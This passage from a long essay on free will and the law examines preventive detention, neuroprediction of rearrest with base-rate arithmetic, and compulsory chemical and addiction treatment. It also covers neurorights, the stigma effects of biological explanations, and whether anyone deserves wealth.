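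Later governments have eased the sentence for people already serving it but have refused to replace it. A 2024 act cut the wait for a licence review from ten years to three, and ended about 1,800 people's licences in a single day that November. In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee recommended that courts resentence everyone still serving an IPP sentence. Conservative ministers rejected this in 2023, and their Labour successors also refused, because it would free some people whom the Parole Board considered dangerous. David Blunkett, the minister who introduced the sentence, has said he regrets it.

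### Mass imprisonment under desert

Sceptics can reply, as Caruso does about the United States, that states that punish people because they deserve it have locked up far more of them. California is the clearest example because it changed from one justification to the other. When its law declaring punishment the purpose of imprisonment took effect in 1977, the state held about 20,000 prisoners. By 2006 it held more than 170,000. Legislators had found it easy to vote for longer terms, and Jerry Brown, the governor who signed the law, later considered it a mistake.

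The reply shows that believing in desert does not keep sentences short, but not that desert caused the growth. Many of California's longest terms came from its 1994 "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious or violent convictions got 25 years to life for a third felony, even a minor theft. The law makes little sense as retribution, because nobody deserves 25 years for stealing golf clubs. When the Supreme Court upheld one man's sentence for that crime in 2003, the leading opinion defended it mainly as a way to keep repeat offenders off the streets.

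Finland changed direction in the same decade and got the opposite result. Its reformers had also lost faith in treatment, and its legislators, like California's, said that punishment should fit the crime. But the two legislatures disagreed about how much punishment that meant, and Finnish reformers thought their country's sentences were already too long. In 1971 parliament restricted preventive detention to dangerous violent offenders, and the number of people held under it fell from about 200 to a few dozen. Over the next two decades the country's imprisonment rate roughly halved.

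## Predicting and changing offenders' brains, and the rights at stake

A state that keeps any form of preventive detention needs somebody to predict who will be violent. In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of killing a police officer. Texas law allowed a death sentence only if the jury also found that he would remain a threat to society. The Marshall Project's *A Dangerous Brain* (2018) reports that two psychiatrists told the jury there was a "one hundred percent and absolute chance" of further violence. Neither had examined him. The jury sentenced Barefoot to death. When his case reached the US Supreme Court in 1983, the American Psychiatric Association told the judges that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times out of three, but the court upheld the sentence.

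Statistical tools have since done better than psychiatrists' unaided opinions, and some neuroscientists hope that brain scans will improve them further.

### Predicting rearrest from brain scans

In the best-known attempt, *Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (2013), Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues scanned 96 men who were soon to leave two New Mexico prisons. Each man had to press a button when he saw the letter X but not when he saw a K. Since 84% of the letters were Xs, the men got used to pressing and wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the Ks. The researchers measured how strongly the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people notice and correct mistakes, responded to these errors. They then followed the men's criminal records for nearly three years on average.

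Police rearrested about 53% of the men, including 60% of the half whose brains had responded more weakly to mistakes and 46% of the other half. After allowing for age, addiction and psychopathy scores, the researchers estimated that weak responders had about twice the odds of rearrest.

Despite the doubled odds, a parole board that relied on the scan alone, keeping the weak responders in prison and releasing the others, would have judged only about 55 of the 96 men correctly. Of the 48 weak responders, about 29 were rearrested and 19 were not. Of the 48 strong responders, about 22 were rearrested and 26 were not. If the board had assumed that every man would be rearrested, it would have been correct for about 51.

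Even this is generous, because a model nearly always fits the people it was built on better than anyone else. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data*, Poldrack (2013) reanalysed the published data by repeatedly fitting the model to 90% of the men and testing it on the remaining 10%. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always forecasting a 50% chance. The score was 0.214 without the brain measure and 0.207 with it. Poldrack concluded that the scan carries some information about rearrest, but that the gain is "exceedingly small".

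Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain measures could ever outperform existing tools on their own. They thought courts might most easily accept them for decisions such as access to treatment, where less is at stake than in sentencing. Only nine of the men were rearrested for violence, too few to analyse, so the study provides very little evidence about the kind of danger that might justify confining someone.

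Later work has weakened the finding. Allen, in *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, a 2021 dissertation supervised by Aharoni, applied the model to a larger sample of men from the same state. The brain measure did not significantly predict rearrest within four years for felonies overall, non-violent felonies or violent felonies. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, studied 248 women and found the opposite of the original pattern. Women whose brains responded *more* strongly to mistakes were more likely to be rearrested for non-violent felonies. Given one woman who was rearrested and one who was not, a model using age and psychopathy scores would rank the rearrested woman as riskier about 68% of the time. Adding the scan raised this to 70%.

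A measure whose link to risk is reversed between men and women may still reflect something real, and Allen and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the reversal, including anxiety in the scanner. But a court that applied the men's result to women would have treated the safer women as the more dangerous ones.

Some newer studies report much higher accuracy. Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, put the accuracy of existing risk tools at 65 to 75% and cite research in which adding biological measures raised it to as much as 82%. But samples in this field are often small, and several of the studies that Allen and colleagues list had between 44 and 127 participants. Machine learning studies have weaknesses too. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*,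 reviewed 40 models, most of them unrelated to brain scans, and found that researchers had tested only about one in twelve on outside data. They judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

### How many harmless people would a test detain?

Suppose a test is right about 70% of the people who will commit a violent offence and 70% of those who will not. If the state detains everyone the test flags, the number of harmless people it detains depends on the base rate, which is how common violence is in the group tested.

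Suppose 10% of 1,000 released prisoners will be violent, close to the rate of violent rearrest among Aharoni's men. A test that is right about 70% of both the violent and the nonviolent flags 70 of the 100 violent people and 270 of the 900 others. If the state detains all 340, about four in five of them would have harmed nobody. In general, if *b* is the base rate and the test is right about a share *a* of both groups, the proportion of detained people who are dangerous is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

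| People in 1,000 who will be violent | Test accuracy | Detained | Dangerous | Harmless | Dangerous but released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 340 | 70 | 270 | 30 |
| 100 | 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 70% | 304 | 7 | 297 | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 108 | 9 | 99 | 1 |

The last two rows better fit people with no convictions, such as the robber's younger brother. His addiction puts his own risk above 1%, but the base rate among young men in general is low. If a state screened them, even a test far better than any now available would flag eleven harmless people for each dangerous one.

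Real figures follow the same pattern. *Predicting Violent Behavior* describes a model that sorted American service members by their risk of committing a violent crime. In a follow-up group of 43,248 people, 16 committed one. Half of the 16 were among the 5% the model rated most dangerous, but that 5% contained more than 2,000 people, and more than 99% of them committed no violent crime during the follow-up. OxMIV, a tool for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, clears 94% of those who will not commit a violent crime, but according to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, only 11% of the people it flags go on to commit one.

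By the same arithmetic, the tests are much better at identifying people who are safe. In the table's first row, 630 of the 660 people released would not be violent. A prison system could use such a test to release people early, which would be far less unjust than using it to keep them in. Early release would fit the sceptics' wish to empty American prisons, but the test would not help them decide whom to quarantine.

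A murder is worse than a year's confinement, as a defender of detention can point out, but we would still have to decide how many harmless people to lock up to prevent one murder, and we cannot decide that from a brain scan. Mistakes are also hard to correct, because a harmless man in detention cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, point out that more than 200 tools for assessing the risk of violence already exist, with little reliable and unbiased evidence about their accuracy.

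### Drugs that lower testosterone

If the state could remove the danger offenders pose, it might not need to detain them. A neurointervention is a drug, implant or other treatment that acts on the brain to change behaviour, and some legal systems already impose one kind on sex offenders.

Testosterone acts on the brain to sustain sexual desire. Certain drugs, usually injected every month or every few months, sharply reduce testosterone production, which weakens desire for as long as treatment continues. In 1996 California became the first American state to write this treatment into law. A person paroled after a second conviction for certain sexual offences against a child under thirteen must have the injections, starting a week before release and continuing until the authorities decide he no longer needs them. He may choose surgical castration instead.

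South Korea has gone further. Since 2011, its courts have been able to order up to fifteen years of injections without the offender's consent. In 2015 the country's constitutional court accepted compulsory treatment in principle, but objected that judges ordered the drugs at sentencing, perhaps many years before release, and that nobody then had to check whether the man still needed them. In England treatment is voluntary, though in 2025 the government said it would extend a trial to twenty prisons and consider making treatment compulsory.

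The drugs plainly reduce sexual desire, but it is less clear that they prevent crime, because some men attack out of anger or a wish for control. A 2015 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found only seven trials of drugs for sexual offenders, with 138 participants in all, and could not establish whether the drugs reduced reoffending. The drugs can also thin the bones and cause weight gain.

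Newer methods are further from use in prisons. One sends a weak electric current through the scalp, and some studies have linked it to less aggression, but Haveman and colleagues say it needs more research.

Many doctors would give such treatment only to an offender who agrees to it. But an offender who must choose between an injection and prison is under heavy pressure, and Haveman and colleagues describe the voluntariness of consent as a major concern. Still, refusing to offer the choice does not clearly respect him more, since he then stays in prison.

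### Douglas's argument for compulsory treatment

In his 2014 article *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher and co-author of the paper on risk tools, asked why consent should matter so much here when nobody asks prisoners whether they agree to prison.

1. People have a right to move about and associate with others freely, but someone who commits a serious crime can become liable to imprisonment without his consent.
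2. If a crime can weaken those rights, it might also weaken the right to bodily integrity, the right not to have others interfere with one's body.
3. Nobody has shown that bodily integrity is so much stronger than freedom of movement that a crime could weaken the one and leave the other untouched.
4. So some compulsory medical treatment of offenders may be permissible.

Douglas draws a modest conclusion and does not say that courts should impose any particular drug. There would be other reasons to reject a dangerous or useless treatment. But the argument is hard to dismiss, because five years in prison will harm most people far more than an injection would, and many prisoners would choose the injection.

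Defenders of bodily integrity can answer that the state may quarantine a man to save other people's lives but may not take one of his kidneys to do so. This example shows that people have strong protection against grave intrusions, but it is much weaker evidence that a small intrusion is always worse than a long confinement. States already permit some small intrusions, such as taking blood from suspected drunk drivers.

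Jared Craig gave a better reply to Douglas in 2016, arguing that interfering directly with an offender's brain violates a right to mental integrity that imprisonment leaves largely intact. In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel had distinguished influences that reach us through our senses and thinking, such as arguments we can consider and reject, from those that bypass our thinking and change the brain directly. A prisoner who takes a course on anger can reject what it teaches, but he cannot stop a drug from affecting his brain by disagreeing with it.

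The distinction is real, but prison does not fall entirely on one side of it. Borbón's *Neurosociology and Penal Neuroabolitionism* (2022) cites a pilot study in which prisoners' self-control and attention had deteriorated after three months in prison. The prisoners did not consent to this change and could not argue with it. Douglas can fairly ask why deliberately improving someone's brain should be worse than damaging it as a foreseeable side effect. One answer is that letting a state choose what its prisoners want is more dangerous than letting it run bad prisons, because the government could then change desires that are inconvenient to it but harmless to everyone else.

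European human rights law does not settle whether states may force brain treatment on offenders. The right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention protects both body and mind, but states may restrict it to prevent crime. Haveman and colleagues conclude that any forced brain treatment would have to serve its purpose, be proportionate, and be used only where nothing milder would work. Stimulating the brain through the scalp barely touches the body, so it would easily pass a test that considered only bodily intrusion, even if it changed a person's emotions a great deal. Courts have not yet decided how far the law protects the mind. Haveman and colleagues add that prisoners might also have a right to receive safe and effective treatment, because it could help them regain their freedom.

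Free will sceptics have a particular difficulty with Douglas's argument. Douglas says that offenders become liable by committing a crime, but the quarantine model bases liability on dangerousness and requires the state to use the mildest measure that works. If a monthly injection would make a man safe to release, it looks milder than quarantine, and the state would seem to have a duty to use it. Yet he might prefer confinement and be competent to make that choice. The sceptic then needs a rule about who decides which measure is milder. The most plausible rule lets the offender decide, which would exclude compulsory treatment in most cases.

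Cheap treatments could also lead governments to intervene with more people. Few governments would quarantine 304 people to stop seven, but some might think it reasonable to give them all a drug.

### Penal neuroabolitionism

Borbón, a Colombian legal scholar, combines the denial of free will with a much older campaign to abolish prisons. Sociologists and criminologists such as Nils Christie and Louk Hulsman argued that criminal law is an illegitimate way to control people by inflicting pain. Borbón adds evidence from brain science to their case and calls his position penal neuroabolitionism. He wants governments to make prisons more humane in the medium term and to abolish them in the long term, replacing them with restorative, civil and therapeutic measures.

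He gives three main reasons. Prison damages the minds of people who often have mental disorders already. Neuroscience can help explain how poverty, violence and malnutrition affect the brain, so it can guide social programmes that prevent crime. And the idea of free will, which he regards as false, helps the state justify punishing individuals and leaving the causes of crime alone.

The first two reasons are better than the third, and neither depends on free will. Someone who thinks every prisoner freely chose his crime can still object to a punishment that makes prisoners less able to control themselves. Borbón supports the third reason with the experiments by Libet, Soon and Fried, which did not test deliberate choices. His conclusion is more careful. He says only that criminal law "might lose its foundations" if neuroscience can show this. Even if the state benefits from people's belief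 in free will, that would not make the belief false.

Borbón rejects the use of brain technology to predict danger, which he calls unnecessary, inaccurate and an affront to human dignity. Yet he ends by suggesting that neuroscience might one day "intervene in brains that clearly present severe pathologies" related to deviant behaviour. He does not say who would identify these people, or whether they could refuse. Doctors would have to decide that a pathology was likely to lead to crime, which is itself a prediction of danger. If prisons were abolished and nobody was responsible for anything, a person could no longer choose a prison sentence over treatment.

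### Do rights depend on free will?

People can easily slide from "nobody has free will" to "nobody's choices need respecting". They might think that if a patient's refusal is just the output of a brain, a doctor with better information could overrule it.

These rights do not legally depend on free will. In England, a patient can refuse an operation if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a decision. Whether her decision had causes is not part of the test. A court may set aside a contract because one party was a child or signed it under threat, but not because his upbringing shaped his preferences. Most adults can vote without having to demonstrate any ability. Where these rights depend on a capacity, it is competence, and free will sceptics such as Pereboom and Caruso accept that most adults are competent because they can understand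 reasons and act on them.

Rights against suffering depend even less on free will. Torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, and the ban on it covers babies and people with severe dementia. If anything, a free will sceptic who thinks nobody deserves to suffer has an extra reason to support the ban.

Some philosophers tie rights more closely to free will. Kant held that human dignity comes from the freedom to act on the moral law, so anyone who accepts this and then gives up free will needs another basis for dignity. That basis could be the ability to reason, or the fact that people care how their lives go.

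The remaining conflict is over what the state may do to a competent adult because he is dangerous. Someone who believes punishment must be deserved can hold that the state must wait until the robber's brother commits a crime, and that a sex offender's desires are his own business once his term ends. Both protections treat a person as someone who will answer for his choices later. Without that idea, officials have less reason to wait and can more easily adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude permanently.

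### A right to free will?

Some scientists and lawyers think that existing rights are too weak for the coming neurotechnology. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, of Columbia University, leads a campaign for "neurorights", new human rights to protect the brain and the mind. The five rights on his group's list are mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from bias. The campaigners take the right to free will to mean roughly that people should keep ultimate control over their decisions, without hidden manipulation by neurotechnology.

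Chile was the first country to act, amending its constitution in 2021 to say that science and technology must respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an EEG headset and sued its American maker, Emotiv, over its storage of his brain data. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for him, ordering Emotiv to delete the data and the Chilean authorities to examine the device. The judges based their decision on privacy and mental integrity, and neither the ruling nor the amendment relied on a right to free will.

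In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It urges governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require informed consent. The recommendation is not binding and builds mainly on human rights that states have already accepted.

Critics have focused on the right to free will in particular. José Muñoz's letter to *Nature*, *Chile — right to free will needs definition*, appeared in 2019, when Chile was preparing its reform. In a 2021 article, Diego Borbón and Luisa Borbón objected that lawmakers should not enshrine something whose existence is in dispute. Bublitz argued in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022) that the campaign adds rights without showing what the existing ones fail to protect.

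The objection is strong. If free will requires determinism to be false, no parliament can guarantee it. If sceptics are right, the law would promise people something that nobody has. On a compatibilist reading, a right to free will makes sense, because hidden manipulation can stop people from acting on their own reasons. But it then protects much the same thing as the rights to mental integrity and freedom of thought. Campaigners can answer that laws often use disputed words such as "dignity", and that courts give them meaning case by case.

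The idea of free will would give a court little help in deciding about compulsory treatment. Suppose a man on testosterone-lowering drugs says he can think about something other than sex for the first time and now acts as he has always wanted to. His lawyer could argue that the drug restored his free will. A man who hates the same drug's effects on him could argue that it took his away. A right to refuse the injection would protect the second man without stopping the first from having it, and neither would have to prove anything about free will.

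## Addiction, mental illness and economic merit

The robber's younger brother has the same addiction but has committed no crime, so a criminal court has no reason to deal with him. In the Canadian province of Alberta, however, his mother will soon be able to ask the state to detain him for treatment. Outside criminal law, someone who is said to be unable to control what he does may receive sympathy, medical care or money, but he may also lose the right to decide for himself.

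### Addiction as a brain disease

In 1997 Alan Leshner, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in *Science* that addiction is a brain disease. His successor, Nora Volkow, set out the mechanism with two colleagues in 2016. Drugs such as heroin and cocaine release a surge of dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn what to pursue. With repeated use, the brain reacts more strongly to anything linked with the drug, such as the street where someone buys it, and less strongly to ordinary pleasures. Stopping brings anxiety and low mood, which another dose relieves. The prefrontal regions that help people resist urges also work less well. Volkow and her colleagues conclude that addicted people need treatment rather than moral condemnation or punishment.

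Gene Heyman, a psychologist, reached a different conclusion in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). Part of his evidence is Lee Robins's study of American soldiers who became addicted to heroin or other opiates in Vietnam. Only about 12% became addicted again, even briefly, within three years of coming home, and few had any treatment there. In a 2011 study of national survey data, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that half of people who become dependent on cocaine stop being dependent within about five years, and half of those who become dependent on alcohol do so within about fourteen.

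Addicted people also respond to incentives. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial in which 40 cocaine patients received counselling. Half could also earn vouchers for goods by passing urine tests. These patients went an average of 11.7 weeks in a row without cocaine, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. Heyman infers that people with addictions still choose, but choose badly because they give too much weight to the next few hours.

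Defenders of the disease model reasonably reply that many diseases clear up without treatment, and that surveys probably overstate recovery in the worst cases because they miss people who have died and many who are living on the street. But the brain changes do not prove a loss of control, since learning the piano changes the brain too. Only behaviour can show how well a person responds to reasons, and the voucher trial suggests that many addicted people do respond to them, though with more difficulty than others.

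This leaves room for a position between excusing addicted people altogether and blaming them as if stopping were easy. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has worked in a clinic for people with personality disorders, recommends "responsibility without blame". Clinicians ask patients to answer for what they do, because patients who think they can't change are unlikely to, but clinicians do not reproach them for it. Sceptics such as Pereboom could accept this approach, since it is concerned with what the patient does next. It would also let a court hold the robber responsible for threatening the shopkeeper, and let a doctor treat his addiction without reproaching him.

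### Compulsory treatment

Alberta's government describes addiction much as the disease model does. In *Compassionate intervention*, it writes that untreated addiction can lead to a person "losing their ability to make good decisions". The province's Compassionate Intervention Act became law in May 2025. The scheme will start in spring 2027, according to the government's *Stronger protections for Albertans in care* (2026).

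A relative, a health professional or a police officer can apply to have someone assessed. If a lawyer on a new commission thinks the person will more likely than not cause harm without intervention, police can take the person to a secure centre for up to 72 hours. A panel of a lawyer, a doctor and a member of the public then decides whether to order treatment, for up to three months in a locked centre or six months in the community. The panel can renew either order. The person can have a lawyer and appeal.

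According to the Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre's *Mandatory Drug Treatment* (2025), the act allows an adult to be detained if his substance use is likely to cause substantial harm to himself or others within a reasonable time. He need not have lost control of it. The act defines capacity separately, as the ability to understand a treatment decision and appreciate its consequences. People who have capacity may refuse some treatment, but not monitoring, assessment or certain drugs, so the legislators must have expected some of those detained to be capable of deciding for themselves. The robber's brother could be held in a locked facility for three months even if he understood exactly what his drug use was doing to him.

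Dan Williams, the minister who introduced the bill, also made an argument that fits Heyman's view better than the disease model. In April 2025, according to the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Alberta Hansard* (2025), he called addiction a "deadly disease" but pointed to pilots and doctors, who must stay sober or lose their licences. Such schemes seem to work. In a 2008 study of American programmes for doctors, Thomas McLellan and colleagues found that 81% of the 647 who completed treatment and returned to supervised practice had no positive drug or alcohol test over five years. But a doctor can refuse and give up his licence, and has a career to go back to if he agrees, whereas someone in a locked centre cannot leave and may have neither a job nor a home to return to.

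The evidence for forcing people into treatment is much weaker. Janet Eremenko, an opposition member, told the legislature about a 2023 review of 42 studies. Only seven found better results with involuntary treatment, mostly because people stayed in treatment longer, and only one found that it reduced drug use. Williams had said there was no evidence that compulsory treatment does not work, but the government should have to show that it works, since it is taking away people's liberty.

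Compulsory treatment may also be dangerous. Massachusetts courts can commit addicted people for up to 90 days. The Alberta Civil Liberties Research Centre cites addiction doctor Sarah Wakeman as saying that people committed this way are twice as likely to die of an overdose as people who choose treatment. People committed by courts are probably more severely ill to begin with, so the treatment may not explain all of the difference. But people lose their tolerance to opioids when they stop using them, so a relapse after release can easily kill them. Defenders of compulsory treatment can fairly answer that doing nothing is dangerous too, since 1,414 people died of drug poisoning in Alberta in 2024.

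A government can adopt coercive policies towards homeless and mentally ill people without rejecting free will. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 24 July 2025, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), contains no claim about addicted people's brains or their power to choose. Trump cited public safety and the inability of some people on the streets to care for themselves. He told officials to help states adopt "maximally flexible" standards for committing people with mental illness to institutions, and to see whether federal grants could favour states and cities that move homeless people into treatment. He also ordered officials to assess whether homeless people arrested for federal crimes are "sexually dangerous persons", who can be confined under a federal law similar to the one Kansas used to confine Hendricks.

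In British Columbia, by contrast, once a hospital had admitted someone against his will for a mental disorder, the law presumed him unable to decide about his own psychiatric treatment, even if he could, and let the hospital's director consent for him. In July 2026, as Mach (2026) reports in *BC Supreme Court*, Justice Lauren Blake ruled this unconstitutional and gave the legislature six months to replace it. The disability organisation that sued had challenged only the power to treat patients without asking whether they could decide, not the power to detain them. Blake thought the rule reinforced the stereotype that people with mental disorders lack capacity. Someone who believes brain research has shown that nobody is in control could easily make the same mistake and presume that everyone lacks capacity.

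### Biological explanations and stigma

Campaigners have often hoped that describing mental illness as a brain disease would make people kinder to those who have it. *The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) pooled 28 experiments in which some participants read an explanation that attributed a disorder to biological causes, such as genes or brain chemistry. *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) pooled seven experiments that dealt only with the brain and nervous system. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the 2018 analysis.

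| Attitude to people with the disorder | Any biological explanation (Kvaale and colleagues) | Brain explanations only (Loughman and Haslam) |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 (−0.73 to 0.26) |
| Belief that they are dangerous | 0.20 | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.47) |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.26 | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) |
| Wish to keep a distance | no clear effect | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.43) |

These effects are small. It is safer to say that nobody knows whether brain explanations reduce blame. Loughman and Haslam conclude that they do not, but they had only four experiments on blame, and the interval is wide. Kvaale and colleagues warned that their result on danger might reflect publication bias. In Loughman and Haslam's seven experiments, the comparison group read about psychological or social causes, so those explanations may have reduced fear without the brain explanations increasing it.

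Still, the pattern matters for the sceptics' hopes. Loughman and Haslam suggest that people think of a brain disorder as a fixed defect at the core of a person, and that they may expect someone with a faulty brain to be unpredictable because they see the brain as the source of self-control. If so, the belief that patients can't help their behaviour both lowers blame and raises fear, as it can for defendants in court. *How Will the Mild Encephalitis Hypothesis of Schizophrenia Influence Stigmatization?* describes a survey of 1,241 people with similar results. Those who believed in genetic causes wanted milder punishment for mentally ill people who had been violent, but they also wanted to keep more distance from the patients' siblings.

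Research on addiction points the same way, though less consistently. According to *The Role of Genetic Explanations of Substance Use Disorders in Shaping Stigma*, genetic explanations reliably reduce blame but have mixed effects on other attitudes. In a 2021 experiment, John Kelly and colleagues gave each of 3,635 American adults one of six descriptions of a person with an opioid problem. Participants blamed the person least when the description called the condition a "chronically relapsing brain disease". They were less afraid of the person and more hopeful about recovery when the description called the condition a "problem".

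### Does anyone deserve to be rich or poor?

If Sapolsky's graduate did not earn his place at the ceremony, he did not earn the salary that followed, and the man emptying the bins does not deserve his low wage. Caruso agrees, and has argued since 2014 that belief in just deserts helps maintain inequality because well-off people can tell themselves that the poor caused their own poverty.

Caruso argued about this with Daniel Dennett, who thought luck mostly evens out. Dennett compared life to a marathon, where a runner who starts a few yards behind has plenty of time to catch up. Caruso replied that bad luck tends to lead to more bad luck. A child from a poor home is more likely to go to a weak school, and then to earn less and have worse health. Caruso is probably right about this, since parents' income does predict their children's. But Dennett's theory of responsibility requires only that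 most adults are competent enough to control what they do, not that everyone is equally lucky.

That competence also does not show that people deserve their incomes, which depend on what other people want to buy, how many others can do the job and who inherited what. A compatibilist can say that the robber deserves blame and that a banker does not deserve a hundred times a nurse's pay. The case against economic desert is therefore stronger than the case against blame, and it hardly depends on denying free will.

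Nobody chooses their genes, and genetic differences partly explain who does well at school and at work. The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden used this to argue for greater equality in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021). Her next book, *Original Sin* (March 2026), is about wrongdoing. According to Nautilus' *The Bad Seed and the Problem of Blame* (2026), a prisoner who had attacked a stranger as a teenager wrote to ask her what makes a boy go bad, and she avoids giving a final answer about blame. But she does not conclude that science removes responsibility. The book opens with an LSD trip on which her boyfriend imagined that he had crashed his car and killed her. She describes the belief behind his terror as "There's nothing you can do about it, and you will be responsible."

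Morris (2026), in *Paige Harden's Original Sin and Free Will*, a hostile review in the magazine *Quillette*, argues that by holding people responsible without free will, Harden revives the theology she rejects. If all behaviour has natural causes, he says, then either responsibility is compatible with that or it does not exist. He accuses Harden of dodging the choice in *The Genetic Lottery* by holding people responsible only for whatever known causes leave unexplained. If that is her view, he is right to object, because a person's responsibility would then shrink with every new genetic study. (Eagleman's worry about courts and scanners is similar.)

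Morris's dilemma is less damaging to *Original Sin*, because Harden can hold the prisoner responsible in the forward-looking sense that sceptics accept. Her position would revive original sin only if she thought people deserved to suffer for a nature they did not choose. The genetic evidence also leaves much unexplained. In a 2021 study of about 1.5 million people that Harden worked on, a genetic score accounted for only about 10% of the variation between people in impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour.

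Even if nobody deserves wealth, it does not follow that the state should redistribute it. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can be entitled to things they did nothing to deserve. Nobody deserves two healthy kidneys, but that does not give the state a claim to one of them. On the sceptic's view, the poor do not deserve a larger share either, so redistribution needs another reason, such as the good that money does for people who have little of it. That reason is strong whether or not anyone has free will.

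In 2020 Brett Mercier and colleagues reported that people who believe more strongly in free will are more accepting of economic inequality, and found the same link in World Values Survey data from more than 65,000 people in 34 countries. But that survey asks how much free choice and control people feel they have over their own lives. Richer people have more control, and may accept inequality more readily because they benefit from it. Krishna Savani and Aneeta Rattan tested for cause and effect in six experiments, published in 2012. Americans prompted to think about choice were less troubled by facts about inequality and less willing to tax the rich. The prompts were brief, like those in the cheating experiments, so the findings should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

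Somebody who thinks the poor are not to blame for their poverty can decide to give them money or decide that they shouldn't be trusted with it. From 2016 to 2023 the Australian government put 80% of some people's benefits on a card that could not be used for alcohol or gambling. In the first areas to introduce the card, nearly everyone on working-age benefits had to use it, whether or not they drank or gambled.

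Robert Owen, the cotton manufacturer and socialist, believed that circumstances form a person's character and that blame is therefore irrational. At his mills in New Lanark, Scotland, in the early nineteenth century, he shortened the working day, opened a school and largely gave up punishment. He also hung a painted wooden block beside each worker that showed black, blue, yellow or white depending on how the worker had behaved the day before.

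American eugenicists did much worse with a similar idea. In 1922 Harry Laughlin published a model law for the compulsory sterilisation of people whose children he thought likely to inherit their failings. His list of the "socially inadequate" included the mentally ill, drug addicts, the homeless and paupers. States sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Laughlin's proposal rested on bad genetics and on a belief that the state should decide who has children, neither of which follows from denying free will. Clarence Darrow, the lawyer who saved Leopold and Loeb from execution, denied free will all his life. In 1926 he published an attack on the eugenicists because he was appalled by how sure they were of their right to meddle in other people's lives.
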